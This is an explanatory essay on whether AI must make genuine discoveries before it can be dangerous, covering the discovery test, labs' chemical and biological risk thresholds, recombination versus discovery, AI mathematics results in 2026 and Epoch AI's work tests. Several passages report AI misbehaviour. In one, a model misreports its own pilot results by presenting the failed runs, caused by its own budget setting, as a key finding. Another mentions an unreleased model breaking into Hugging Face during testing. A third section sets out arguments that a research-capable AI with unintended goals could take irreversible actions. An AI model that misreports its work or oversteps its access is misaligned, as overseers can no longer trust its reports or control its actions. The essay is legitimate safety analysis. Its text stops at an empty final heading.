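# Whether dangerous AI capability requires genuine novel discovery

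## The discovery test and the claim that danger needs discovery

The discovery test is a way to judge whether an artificial intelligence (AI) is generally intelligent by checking whether it has made original discoveries in science or mathematics. Sceptics about large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have applied it since at least 2023. Some people also conclude that an AI that discovers nothing cannot do anything catastrophic, such as helping someone make a weapon that kills thousands, taking control away from humanity, or building a much stronger successor to itself.

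To reach the conclusion from the test, one also needs the discovery requirement, the claim that an AI must be able to make genuine discoveries before it can cause a catastrophe. Because the test concerns only how intelligent a system is, one can accept it and reject the requirement, or the reverse. The two best-known proponents of the test were not discussing danger when they proposed it.

### Patel's question and Wolf's essay

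In August 2023, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes Claude. Patel asked why language models, with nearly all written human knowledge in memory, had not made a single new connection that led to a discovery. He suggested that even a moderately intelligent person who had memorised that much would notice that two things cause the same symptom and see a cure in it. The question is a good one because human researchers often miss a connection when nobody has read both of the relevant literatures, and that explanation doesn't apply to a model trained on both.

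Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, made the test much stricter in March 2025. In *The Einstein AI model*, he replied to an essay in which Amodei had predicted a "compressed 21st century", with a hundred years of discoveries arriving in five to ten. Wolf expected "a country of yes-men on servers" instead, and used his own career to argue the point. He had been a straight-A student who could see where a professor was heading and predict the exam questions. As a doctoral student, he found that he was a mediocre researcher who could not invent anything that wasn't already in a book, apart from useless variations on known theory. In his view, great scientists differ from top students in more than ability, because they ask what would follow if everybody were wrong, as Copernicus did about the sun and Einstein did about the speed of light.

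Wolf doubts that the usual benchmarks can detect this skill. Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath, two collections of very hard questions, have definite answers that somebody already knows, like the exams he used to do well in. He would rather test whether a model can challenge its own training data, take bold counterfactual approaches, make general proposals from tiny hints and ask questions that open new lines of research. He suggests picking a recent discovery that the model cannot have read about and seeing whether it starts asking the right questions. He admits that this is difficult because most models learn from nearly everything people have written.

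Wolf also said in advance which achievements would not meet his standard. He considered Move 37, the startling move that the program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, still a straight-A answer to a question posed by the rules of Go. He said the same of a mathematical proof more elegant than the best human ones, which he expected from AI soon. For him, the real equivalent of an Einstein would be a system that invented Go, an example he repeated in June 2025 (Fortune, 2025). In mathematics, it might be a system that connected unrelated fields and so opened a new area of research.

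Patel and Wolf set quite different bars, then. Patel asked for a new connection between known facts. That is recombination, the production of something useful by joining or adapting ideas and techniques that already exist, and his complaint was that models did not manage even this. Wolf asked for something nearer to a new principle, an idea that nobody could readily reach by joining or adapting existing ones. (He does not hold to it consistently. One of his examples is CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that biologists had known for some 25 years before Jennifer Doudna and Emmanuelle Charpentier proposed to edit genes with it, and a new use for a known mechanism looks a lot like recombination.)

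AI systems have since solved famous open problems in mathematics, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports solutions to two open problems in the physics of black holes. These results meet Patel's standard for discovery but may not meet Wolf's, since he had already written that solving a problem somebody else has posed, however brilliantly, is what good students do.

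### The inference to safety

Written out, the argument from the test to safety has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Current AI only recombines what people already know.
2. Causing a catastrophe requires genuine discovery.
3. So current AI cannot cause a catastrophe.

The argument is valid only if "discovery" means the same thing throughout, and it is hard to find a meaning that makes both premises plausible. Suppose it means what Wolf has in mind, the kind of paradigm shift that he thinks happens once or twice a year and usually ends in a Nobel prize. Premise 1 then has a decent chance of being true, but premise 2 becomes the claim that nobody can cause a catastrophe without doing science at Einstein's level, which is hard to believe. If any useful new connection counts as a discovery, premise 2 seems less strange, because a complicated plot usually requires someone to adapt something.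 But premise 1 is then false, since current systems already make such connections.

More importantly, premise 2 can be false even if premise 1 is true. German chemists discovered the nerve agent sarin in 1938, and anyone who has made it since has worked from what they found. A system that could only retrieve, explain and adapt old knowledge might still raise the risk of an attack by helping people use knowledge they could not have used before. The relevant measure is uplift, which is how much better a person does at a task with AI than with other available resources, usually the internet. Uplift can be large even when every fact involved is decades old. If an attack does need a new idea, a human expert could supply it and use the model for the rest of the work.

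It is hard to name anyone who defends premise 2, and it would be unfair to attribute the discovery requirement to Patel or Wolf. Patel asked why knowledge had not turned into discoveries. Wolf's essay is about whether AI will bring scientific revolutions. He describes obedient models as well suited to the field's current aim of building assistants, but he does not imply that they are harmless.

Perhaps the closest an official document comes to stating Premise 2 is a passage in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the rules by which the company decides whether a model is too dangerous to release or develop further. The introduction says that the limitations of OpenAI's models had so far given the company confidence that they were safe to deploy. It then says that OpenAI is "on the cusp of systems that can do new science", and that these systems are increasingly agentic (able to pursue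 a task over many steps on their own) and will soon be able to create a meaningful risk of severe harm. The passage mentions new science and danger together, but it does not say that the danger depends on the science. It also mentions agency, and a few pages later the framework sets a threshold for threats that involve no new science. Premise 2 seems to be mostly an unstated assumption, which may be why it gets so little scrutiny.

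Premise 2 still matters even though premise 1 is now in doubt. Anyone who accepts premise 2 should conclude that AI could first have caused a catastrophe at about the time it started making discoveries, and that all earlier models, and all cheap models that can't match the inventive ones, are still safe. Without premise 2, we have to worry about those weaker models too, and there are many more of them.

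The sceptic can still concede the point about mathematics and argue that other sciences are different. There is some evidence for this in biology and chemistry. In the system card, or safety report, released with Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, Anthropic listed "weak novel ideation" among the model's shortcomings in work on chemical and biological agents. A version of premise 1 may therefore hold in some fields after it has failed in others, and premise 2 has to be tested separately in each of them.

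### An ingredient of the act, or a sign of other abilities

The discovery requirement can mean two things, and an objection that defeats it on one reading may leave the other untouched.

On the ingredient reading, the harmful act itself involves something new, such as designing a pathogen that has never existed or finding a software flaw that nobody has found. If AI cannot supply the new thing and no human does, the act does not happen. One can assess this reading by listing the steps of the act and checking whether existing knowledge is enough for each. The example of sarin counts directly against the reading, at least for chemical weapons.

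The sign reading is subtler, and the example weakens it much less. The act may contain no new idea, but carrying it out could take months of work in which instructions run out, equipment fails and somebody has to notice that a result is wrong. A defender of the requirement can say that discovery draws on the same abilities as coping with such problems (judgement, persistence, a sense of when one is mistaken), and that a model which never discovers anything, and so fails the discovery test, probably lacks them. Assessing this reading means looking at the model rather than the act, and asking whether models that can't make discoveries also lack these abilities.

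Anthropic's verdict on Mythos 5.1 shows how easy it is to mix the two readings in practice. The company concluded that the model could not replace the scarce experts a team would need to develop a new weapon. Its four reasons were the weak ideation already mentioned, poor strategic judgement, poor technical calibration (roughly, not knowing how far to trust its own figures), and a tendency to make mistakes that only someone with considerable expertise would catch. Weak ideation is a missing ingredient, but the other three would hamper even a project with nothing novel in it, so they fit the sign reading. Finding all four in one model is only weak evidence that they go together, because a model could have four separate weaknesses without a common cause.

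Wolf's own story counts against the claim that danger requires discovery. He remembers being a student who could not invent but could do almost anything in a book very well. If today's models resemble that student, their failure to discover is a poor guide to how well they would perform a task that is already written down. Wolf also attributes the failure partly to incentives, because developers want compliant assistants and have not found a way to reward models for questioning what they know. A model that does not challenge textbooks because it was never rewarded for doing so may still be good at following them. The analogy with a student is limited, though, because exams do not include the months of failing equipment.

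### Known and novel threats in the companies' own rules

The companies that build the strongest models have had to decide when a model is dangerous enough to need special protection. For biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic and OpenAI both distinguish known threats from novel ones, and both set their first threshold at known threats.

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect on 8 July 2026 has one threshold for "non-novel" weapons and another for "novel" ones. Anthropic calls these CB-1 and CB-2 in its system cards. OpenAI defined its two levels, High and Critical, in its April 2025 framework. The table summarizes the current definitions.

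| Threshold | Whom the model would help | To do what | What the company commits itself to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1 | Individuals or groups with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | Make or obtain, and then deploy, non-novel chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage | Filters on what the model will answer, access controls, continual testing for ways round the filters, and protection against theft of the model |
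| Anthropic, CB-2 | A well-resourced team that would otherwise have to recruit one of a few world-leading specialists | Design and deploy a novel agent from start to finish, with potential for catastrophic harm | Protections at least as strong, over a wider range of uses, plus advice to policymakers on the most worrying threats |
| OpenAI, High | "Novices", meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Create known biological or chemical threats | Security for the model during development, and safeguards against misuse before release |
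| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or nobody at all if the model works alone with laboratory equipment | For the expert, develop a highly dangerous novel threat; for the model alone, complete the full engineering or synthesis of a regulated or novel biological threat | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |

In CB-2, Anthropic uses "catastrophic harm" to mean an event comparable to COVID-19 or worse. A "well-resourced team" means, for example, one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities, and Anthropic puts the number of "world-leading specialists" in the hundreds. Both companies also measure a model's help relative to a fixed baseline from the past. For CB-2, Anthropic compares it with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. For High, OpenAI compares it with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. Without a fixed baseline,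 each new model would look harmless merely because the last one was nearly as good.

Both companies have changed their wording since April 2025, Anthropic more than OpenAI. The higher weapons threshold that Anthropic added in March 2025 focused on help to moderately resourced state programmes. Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026 and revised the novel-weapons threshold again on 26 May "to better track the threat model of concern" (Anthropic, 2026).

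OpenAI's definitions have been more stable. In May 2026 the company published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet new legal requirements in California and the European Union. It repeats the biological wording of High and Critical almost unchanged, as the second and third of three tiers. OpenAI is also rewriting its main framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company no longer thought the framework suited the systems it was building. One of OpenAI's unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face during testing, and another, Astra, seemed close to the Critical level for cyberattack. OpenAI was still using the existing framework on 1 September, when it classified Astra as Critical for cybersecurity in *Path to Astra*.

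The companies' existing demands at the lower level matter most for judging the discovery requirement, because neither company waits for a model to show novelty before requiring safeguards. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases a model at High, and it has treated its GPT-5.6 models as High for biological and chemical risk, with matching safeguards. Anthropic treats its recent leading models as having CB-1 capabilities. It applied the CB-1 protections to Mythos 5.1 even though it rated the model's novel ideas as weak. Anthropic did this as a precaution, adding that it is difficult to say with full confidence whether the model passes the threshold. Even so, a company that believed danger requires discovery would have had no reason to apply those protections.

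Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said in a June 2025 interview that AI was not yet creating wholly new and unknown biological threats, and that the company worried more about the replication of threats that experts already knew well. This fits with the framework's criteria, one of which is that a type of danger must be "net new" for OpenAI to track it closely. OpenAI defines an outcome as net new if existing tools could not bring it about at that scale, at that cost or for that kind of attacker. An old weapon would therefore qualify, without any new discovery, if it were in the hands of someone who could never have made it before.

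The companies' rules are evidence, though not proof, that a known weapon plus an AI model is enough for a catastrophe. A threshold reflects what a company fears, and companies have reasons to err on the side of caution. They may benefit commercially too, since a product that sounds dangerous also sounds powerful. Still, these organisations have the fullest access to the models, and they have adopted safeguards against threats that need no discovery, even though those safeguards cost them money and annoy legitimate biologists.

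The rules also give some support to the other side, because both companies regard novel weapons as a separate and graver problem. OpenAI associates High with more frequent terrorist attacks using known agents, and Critical with the possibility of millions of deaths and few defences available to society. OpenAI has begun to measure inventiveness for this reason. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes the company's account of EUREKA-Bench, which grades a model's methods in computational biology on novelty as well as on how accurately they predict results. OpenAI's reasoning is that open-ended scientific creativity could lead to dangerous lines of research that are hard to anticipate. This makes discovery an additional source of danger, but there could still be plenty of danger without it.

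A sceptic could instead make the narrower claim that only the very largest catastrophes require discovery. OpenAI's framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The legal document of May 2026 sets a far lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars in damage from a single incident. The discovery requirement looks weak at either threshold, but it becomes more plausible as the threshold rises towards a pandemic worse than COVID-19. OpenAI's Critical level does not fully support even this narrower claim, because a model could reach that level by making an agent that is already known and regulated, provided it did the whole job without human help.

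## Whether recombining known ideas differs from genuine discovery

The argument from the discovery test to safety starts from the premise that current AI only recombines what people already know. Saying "only" implies that recombination is a lesser thing than discovery. Many economists who study innovation would disagree, because they think nearly everything new comes from recombination. Some philosophers and historians of science think a few ideas are different in kind from recombinations. If the economists are right, the premise gives very little reason to think AI is safe, even if it is true.

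### Invention as recombination

The Austrian economist Joseph Schumpeter gave the recombination view its classic form in *The Theory of Economic Development* (1911). He wrote that to produce something is to combine materials and forces within our reach, and that economic development consists of carrying out "new combinations". He listed five kinds: a new good, a new method of production, a new market, a new source of materials and a new way of organising an industry. An entrepreneur can carry out any of these without learning anything new about nature, and Schumpeter was clear that entrepreneurs need not be inventors.

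Martin Weitzman, an economist at Harvard, made the idea mathematical in *Recombinant Growth* (1998). He compared research to a plant-breeding station, which crosses existing varieties to get better ones. Each of n ideas can pair with n − 1 others, and since this counts every pair twice, the number of pairs is n(n − 1)/2. A thousand ideas therefore give 499,500 pairs, which would take a researcher more than 1,300 years to test at one a day. If, for illustration, 1% of these pairs turned out to be useful, the stock would grow by 4,995 to 5,995 ideas, which make nearly 18 million pairs, almost all of them untried.

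Weitzman concluded that growth may be limited less by our ability to think of new ideas than by our ability to turn possible ideas into usable ones. Selecting good combinations is harder than generating them. A program that printed all 499,500 pairs of 1,000 known ideas would be worthless, while one that picked out the few thousand good pairs would be the greatest inventor in history, even though both programs would only recombine known ideas.

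Patent records partly support this view. In *Invention as a Combinatorial Process* (2014), Youn, Bettencourt and colleagues studied US patents from 1790 to 2010, treating the Patent Office's technology codes for each patent as the invention's ingredients. Inventors refined old combinations and produced new ones at a steady rate throughout, but the creation of new ingredients slowed significantly. The economist Brian Arthur had conjectured that combination explains why technology has accelerated since the industrial revolution. *On singularities in combination-driven models of technological innovation* (2014) builds on his conjecture with a model in which people are less likely to draw on older inventions. If so, the number of combinations people are likely to use grows more slowly than Weitzman's formula implies.

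The patent evidence partly reflects how patents are classified, though. An examiner has to describe an invention with the codes available, so even a radical invention may look like a mixture of old technologies.

In *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact* (2013), Brian Uzzi and colleagues looked for the same pattern in 17.9 million scientific papers. They checked whether each pair of journals in a paper's reference list appeared together more or less often than chance would predict. The most successful papers had mostly conventional pairings plus a few very unusual ones. About 9% of these papers were among the 5% most cited, nearly double the average rate. This suggests that unusual combinations are valuable mainly when they come with a lot of ordinary knowledge. It doesn't show that nothing else is valuable, because a measure built from reference lists can detect only combinations,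 and it can't be applied to a paper with no reference list, such as Einstein's 1905 paper on special relativity.

### The case for a real line

Margaret Boden, a British philosopher and cognitive scientist, distinguished three kinds of creativity in work that began with *The Creative Mind* (1990). Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as a poetic image does. In exploratory creativity, someone finds new possibilities within the rules of an established way of thinking. Move 37, which Wolf considered a mere straight-A answer, would be a good example. Transformational creativity changes the rules, so that people can have thoughts that were previously impossible. One of Boden's examples is August Kekulé's proposal that the benzene molecule is a ring. Chemists had pictured carbon compounds as open strings of atoms, and his proposal opened up a new branch of chemistry.

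Boden's distinction describes results convincingly, since chemists after Kekulé could ask questions that made no sense before, but it is less convincing about how people reach those results. In Boden's own account, people transform a way of thinking by dropping one of its rules or turning a rule into its opposite, as in going from an open string to a closed one. But negating an assumption is an old and rather mechanical recipe. Anyone can apply it to every assumption in chemistry and get a long list of mostly worthless ideas, so the hard part is again knowing which one to keep.

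Thomas Kuhn, in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), distinguished normal science from scientific revolutions. In normal science, researchers solve puzzles within a paradigm, a shared body of theory, methods and model solutions. In a revolution, they replace the paradigm. An essay published by O'Reilly, a technology publisher, interprets Wolf as asking for revolutionary science and agrees that today's AI is not capable of it, but gives normal science much more credit than Wolf did. It argues that thousands of other physicists fitted the pieces together after a dozen or so made the quantum revolution, and that relativity might have lapsed without Arthur Eddington's measurements during the 1919 eclipse. The essay classes combining the results of two papers into a useful third as normal science, and says AI can already do this or nearly so.

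Kuhn's distinction between normal and revolutionary science is about how scientists see the world, which has little to do with how much damage their results can do. Copernicus's revolution produced no weapons, but chemists doing normal science discovered sarin while looking for insecticides.

*A Quest for AI Knowledge* (Gans, 2025) models a version of the distinction between recombination and discovery mathematically. It represents questions as points on a line, with answers that vary randomly along it but tend to be similar for nearby questions. Between two known answers a distance X apart, the uncertainty about a question at distance d from the nearer one is d(X − d)/X, which reaches its maximum of X/4 halfway between them. Beyond the last known answer, the uncertainty equals the distance from that answer, so it keeps growing.

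Gans's example is a drug whose effects are known at doses of 10 mg and 50 mg. If we put the doses into his formula as distances, the uncertainty is 20 × 20 / 40 = 10 at 30 mg and 50 at 100 mg. The AI in his model can reliably predict the drug's effects at 30 mg but is of no use at 100 mg.

This clearly states what people mean when they say that AI only recombines, but Gans assumes it rather than testing it, citing what he calls the prevailing view among experts. His real subject is how scientists would respond to such a tool. In his model, they ignore a weak AI, play safe with a moderate one, and become more ambitious only with a strong one, placing each new discovery exactly where the AI can fill the gap behind it. The model also depends on having a single dimension. The number 30 obviously lies between 10 and 50, but it isn't obvious whether a question that connects geometry with probability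 theory lies between known answers or beyond them.

### Fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome

The best-known test case for this question dates from the 1980s. It concerns Raynaud's syndrome, a disorder in which cold or stress makes small blood vessels constrict, usually in the fingers and toes, which turn white and numb. By then, medical papers had reported that patients often have unusually viscous blood and platelets that clump too easily. Other papers had reported that eating fish oil makes blood less viscous and platelets less prone to clump. The two groups of researchers hardly ever cited each other.

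Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, read the literatures on fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome and combined them in *Fish Oil, Raynaud's Syndrome, and Undiscovered Public Knowledge* (1986). Without doing an experiment, he proposed that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's, which apparently nobody had suggested in print. Three years later, Ralph DiGiacomo and colleagues reported a controlled trial with 32 patients. Fish oil delayed the onset of symptoms in the cold for patients who had Raynaud's on its own, but not for those who had it because of another disease.

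Swanson reasoned that if A affects B and B affects C, then perhaps A affects C. All his facts were already in print. Boden would call this combinational creativity, Kuhn would call it normal science, and it is hard to see a new principle in it. Yet no doctor in 1985 could have looked the answer up, because no document contained it. Most people would call that a modest discovery, and it is almost exactly the kind of connection Patel was asking for.

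Finding a useful chain is harder than the simple form suggests. Thousands of substances affect the blood, and many diseases involve it, so the literature contains an enormous number of chains linking a substance to a disease. In most of them the substance has no useful effect on the disease, since the effect at one link may be too weak to matter at the next, or some other effect may cancel it. Swanson's achievement was to pick a promising chain, and it still took a clinical trial to show that he was right for only some patients.

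### AI mathematics in 2026

Mathematics now offers far more cases for testing the distinction between recombination and discovery. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released a broad range of new results from an internal model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, counted 722 papers on 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems OpenAI had set the model. Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, followed on 20 November with a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, produced using internal Claude models. djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025.

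AI now makes discoveries in mathematics, in any ordinary sense of the word. Three of the results from October suggest different answers to the separate question of whether it does so by recombining known ideas.

One is a long step towards the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the points where the zeta function equals zero. These points determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. OpenAI's model proved that none of them has a real part above 7/8. Mathematicians had previously excluded only a thin, narrowing region. Leech and colleagues call the result's significance unprecedented and quote the number theorist Frank Calegari, who wrote that no one had imagined proving this much without proving the whole hypothesis. On its originality, they quote a verdict of "nothing much", with a question mark. The paper contains a new sieve, a technique for counting the numbers that survive a series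 of filters, but according to the paper, its contribution is to make two existing methods of comparison compatible.

In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer discusses two proofs by OpenAI's model in which he recognised his own work. A favourite trick of his, borrowed from ergodic theory (the study of how systems behave on average over long periods), is to replace a geometric space with a different kind of object that is easier to measure. He had used it in a paper with Sabine Braun, which Hannah Alpert extended. The model used the trick and both papers to solve two problems that, Sauer says, could not be further apart. He calls the solutions "deeply creative" and says he was stunned, even though they clearly recombine known ideas, including his own.

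The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture is the strongest candidate for something more than recombining known ideas. Subhash Khot proposed the conjecture in 2002. It concerns large systems of equations, each of which fixes the difference between two unknowns. The conjecture states that even if some solution satisfies 99% of the equations, finding one that satisfies just 1% is NP-hard, which means roughly that no efficient method exists unless many famously hard problems can also be solved efficiently. Attempts to prove it relied on codes, which are ways of writing out a solution with so much redundancy that a checker can catch errors by looking at only a few positions. People had tried two codes, the long code and the Hadamard code, but could not complete a proof with either.

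Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who has worked on the conjecture since about 2009, read the AI's proof on the night of the release. In text messages published by her husband, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, she told him that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test", which was neither the long code nor the short code but "some alien craziness". Aaronson (2026) noted at the time, in *The Mathocalypse*, that humans appeared to have understood almost none of the proofs so far, though her description does sound like a new principle.

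Moshkovitz then spent several weeks studying the proof with Khot and other specialists. In a talk abstract reproduced in *More podcasts, conversations, talks* (Aaronson, 2026), she described the innovation as a new code construction, "Hadamard with a noise test". The Hadamard code is decades old and specialists had long used noise tests with other codes, so the name makes the construction sound much more like a combination of known ideas. She still regards the code as new, and in a three-hour lecture in November she explained how its tree-like structure avoids the limits of the two older codes.

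I̶t̶ seems that an idea looks most alien before anyone understands it.

The opposite bias is just as easy to fall into, because once experts have explained an idea in familiar terms, people can forget that nobody had put the parts together in over twenty years. The proof at least combines very distant ideas, and specialists could reasonably disagree about whether it does more.

In two counts, only a minority of the 2026 results were counterexamples, which a computer can sometimes find by trying a huge number of cases without any real idea. Leech and colleagues found that 78 of OpenAI's 372 results, or 21%, were counterexamples. Among the 300 most-mentioned problems, djbinder put the share at a fifth for AI, compared with a quarter for human mathematicians over the past decade.

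The better objection is that people posed all these problems. Solving problems from existing lists is a crude measure of discovery, according to *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), and one reason to agree is that a list contains only questions somebody has already thought of. Nicholas Williams, another contributor to Proofs and Prompts, noted that mathematicians also have to work out what the good conjectures should be. Wolf would say the same. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis doesn't settle the matter, since Bernhard Riemann posed the problem in 1859. Three days after the announcement, Calegari, writing as Persiflage in *Initial Thoughts on RH* (2026), was still looking forward to understanding the proof. Calegari also did not know how much of Alpöge's success came from skill in using AI and how much from better models and more computing power.

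### A dilemma for the sceptic

If the economists are right that all discovery is recombination, then an AI that "only" recombines known ideas is doing what inventors do, and that description of it should not reassure anyone.

If instead only new principles count as discovery, most human weapons also involved no discovery, which counts heavily against the claim that dangerous capability requires it. The engineers who built the first British tanks in 1915 and 1916 put armour and guns on a vehicle with caterpillar tracks and a petrol engine, all of which existed before the war. Most conquests needed no new principle either. The atomic bomb is the obvious exception, since it depended on nuclear fission, which chemists in Berlin discovered in December 1938. But fission was in the scientific journals by early 1939, and the bomb's designers started from that published work.

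A sceptic can escape by setting the bar somewhere in between. Perhaps the discoveries that matter are combinations so distant that experts would not readily reach them, and perhaps AI cannot find those and a catastrophe would require one. This is a coherent position, and I̶ 

it is probably the best one available. But both halves of it are now empirical claims, and the first is false in mathematics.

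It also depends heavily on the word "readily". How readily a researcher can reach a combination depends on how many they can test. OpenAI's model solved fewer than one in ten of the problems it received, at an average cost that Leech and colleagues put very roughly at $100 to $1,000 per result, and software can check a formal proof at once. Under those conditions, a model can fail often and still be useful. In biology, a test may take months in a laboratory, and models may also misjudge which ideas are new. AI research lies in between, because a training run produces a clear score but can be expensive. An AI could therefore make many discoveries in one field and few in another, even if its ideas were equally original in both.

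### Four steps of novelty

A four-step scale from recombination to discovery works better for judging particular dangers than a single dividing line, which is too coarse, although the boundaries between the steps are fuzzy.

| Step | What it involves | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Finding and explaining something already on record | Looking up the evidence that fish oil makes blood less viscous |
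| Adaptation | Adjusting a known method or result to new circumstances | Estimating a drug's effect at 30 mg from its effects at 10 mg and 50 mg |
| New combination | Joining known ideas that nobody has joined for that purpose | Swanson's hypothesis about Raynaud's syndrome; the first tanks |
| New principle | Introducing an idea that nobody could readily reach by joining or adapting existing ones | Special relativity; nuclear fission |

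The scale measures novelty against what people have already worked out and recorded, regardless of what the user knows. Boden made a related distinction between ideas that are new to the person who has them and ideas that are new in history. The discovery test requires ideas that are new in history, but an attacker does not need them. A recipe from 1938 counts as retrieval even if the attacker has never seen it and finds it surprising.

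Novelty is also different from difficulty. A procedure that has been in print for decades may still require tacit knowledge, which is practical skill that people learn by doing and that written instructions do not fully convey. A new combination can take an afternoon. A harmful plan usually has many parts, so it makes sense to place each one on the scale separately and see whether any of them needs one of the upper two steps.

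On this scale, retrieval and adaptation may be enough for the known weapons covered by Anthropic's CB-1 threshold. Even CB-2 does not require the kind of discovery Wolf was looking for, because a new combination of known techniques can produce a novel agent.

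## Whether failure to discover reveals other missing abilities

On one reading of the discovery requirement, an AI's inability to do original research is a sign that it probably also lacks the judgement, persistence, error detection and planning needed for a long harmful project, even one that involves no new science.

It is sensible to infer from a person's failure to discover that they may lack other abilities. Someone who has never finished a research project may well struggle with other long, messy projects. Whether the same inference is sensible for AI depends on whether these abilities also occur together in machines.

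### Pessimists who start from science

Some of the AI safety researchers who most expect a catastrophe also connect danger with original science. One of their arguments begins with an AI that can do research on the scale of the Manhattan Project or a cure for cancer. Nobody can write out the steps of such a project in advance, so people can only tell the AI what result they want. The AI will meet varied obstacles that nobody predicted. It can't have memorised a response to each, so it has to invent strategies as it goes and keep those that still lead to the result.

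Proponents of this argument say that an AI like that will behave as though it pursues outcomes. They give a formal condition for this, I(a; g | s) ≤ ε, where a is the AI's actions, g is its goal, s is the later state of the world, and ε is a very small number. I measures how much we can learn about one thing from another. The condition means that once we know how the world turned out, we learn almost nothing more about whether the AI met its goal by looking at what it did. A rule such as "never lie" doesn't satisfy the condition, because we have to look at the AI's actions to see whether it kept the rule.

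From there, the argument leads to catastrophe only if the AI has the wrong goal. Developers train AI by rewarding its outward behaviour, and many goals would produce the same behaviour in training, so the AI may well end up with one that nobody intended. It will also learn new facts and skills during the research, so it will no longer be quite the same system that people tested. And a project equivalent to years of human labour will give it many chances to do something irreversible.

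A related argument places the danger in the plans themselves. Its proponents consider a plan picked at random from all the plans anyone could write down, with shorter plans more likely to be picked. They assume only that the plan would succeed in some hugely ambitious aim, such as running a working copy of a human brain on a computer. They think carrying it out would very probably kill everyone, because most plans for something so difficult would work better with more resources and fewer rivals, and people use resources and can be rivals. The obvious objection is that real AI systems learn from human writing and don't pick plans at random. Proponents reply that a system trained to imitate people can still work very differently inside. This dispute is unsettled, but it matters less here than the direction of the reasoning, which runs from a plan's success to its danger.

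According to both arguments, an AI that can do hard, novel research has the coping abilities, and an AI with those abilities and the wrong goals is dangerous. That makes research ability *sufficient* for danger. The sceptic needs it to be *necessary*, and neither argument gives any reason to think so. In the same way, having a driving licence shows that someone can see, but lacking one doesn't show that they can't. The argument about plans also applies to any result that is hard enough to reach, scientific or not, which would surely include permanent control of a large country.

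Some pessimists expect AI to perform open-heart surgery in ordinary, untidy operating theatres only after it has become good at science in general, because they expect people to find a general reasoner before they find narrow systems for such jobs. If they are right, an AI that fails at science will also lack practical competence, which would help the sceptic's case. But this is a forecast, and it can be tested against current systems.

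### How much a failure can reveal

Research requires more than the coping abilities, and the more it requires, the less we can infer from a failure about any one requirement. Suppose an AI makes a discovery if and only if it has both the coping abilities and originality. Suppose also that half of all systems have the coping abilities, and that originality is independent of them. If only one system in ten is original, 95% of systems will fail to make a discovery, and 47% of those will have the coping abilities. That is close to the 50% we started with, so we learn almost nothing from the failure about whether a system can cope. If nine systems in ten are original, only 9% of the systems that fail will have the coping abilities, so failure is strong evidence that a system lacks them.

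These numbers are invented, and the two qualities are probably correlated, which would make a failure stronger evidence that other abilities are missing. Still, the comparison suggests that a very strict test of discovery is a poor test of other abilities, because almost every competent engineer, surgeon and general would fail Wolf's version. Patel's version, which asks for one useful connection between known facts, is a much better test of ordinary abilities, but AI has now passed it in mathematics.

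### Ordinary work at Epoch AI

AI that succeeds in mathematics may still lack the coping abilities. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, looked for them in October 2026 by giving six models 11 tasks from its staff's real work. The tasks ranged from graphic design to short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The graders used the standards that Epoch applies to its employees, so a score of 100% would mean that a model could take over the task. The two highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

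*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported a second round in November with newer models. As in the first round, Epoch tested six models and none met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, though the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. In the research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by humans.

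In one example from October, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token budget, the amount of text they could produce, too low. As a result, 22% of the runs returned no answer. GPT-6 Astra presented the missing answers as a key finding about what the models could do. A competent research assistant might also set the budget too low, but would probably wonder why so many answers were missing.

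So the models developed mathematical discovery without developing all of the coping abilities. This comparison is between closely related models rather than the same ones, because the models that solved the famous problems were internal. The result counts somewhat against the sign reading, which treats discovery and coping as products of the same underlying ability. It doesn't refute that reading, because the sceptic needs coping to be impossible without discovery, and these models are a case of discovery without much coping.

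Epoch's results also need careful interpretation. The October team dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try, so the remaining tasks were partly the ones AI still failed. Hong and colleagues point out that a score of 65% may reflect the easier items on the list. Anthropic's best score also rose by 17 points between the two rounds, if the rounds are comparable. An attacker's standards would differ from Epoch's too. A cluttered graph doesn't matter to someone building a weapon, but one unnoticed error at a critical step can ruin months of work.

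### Two failed research projects

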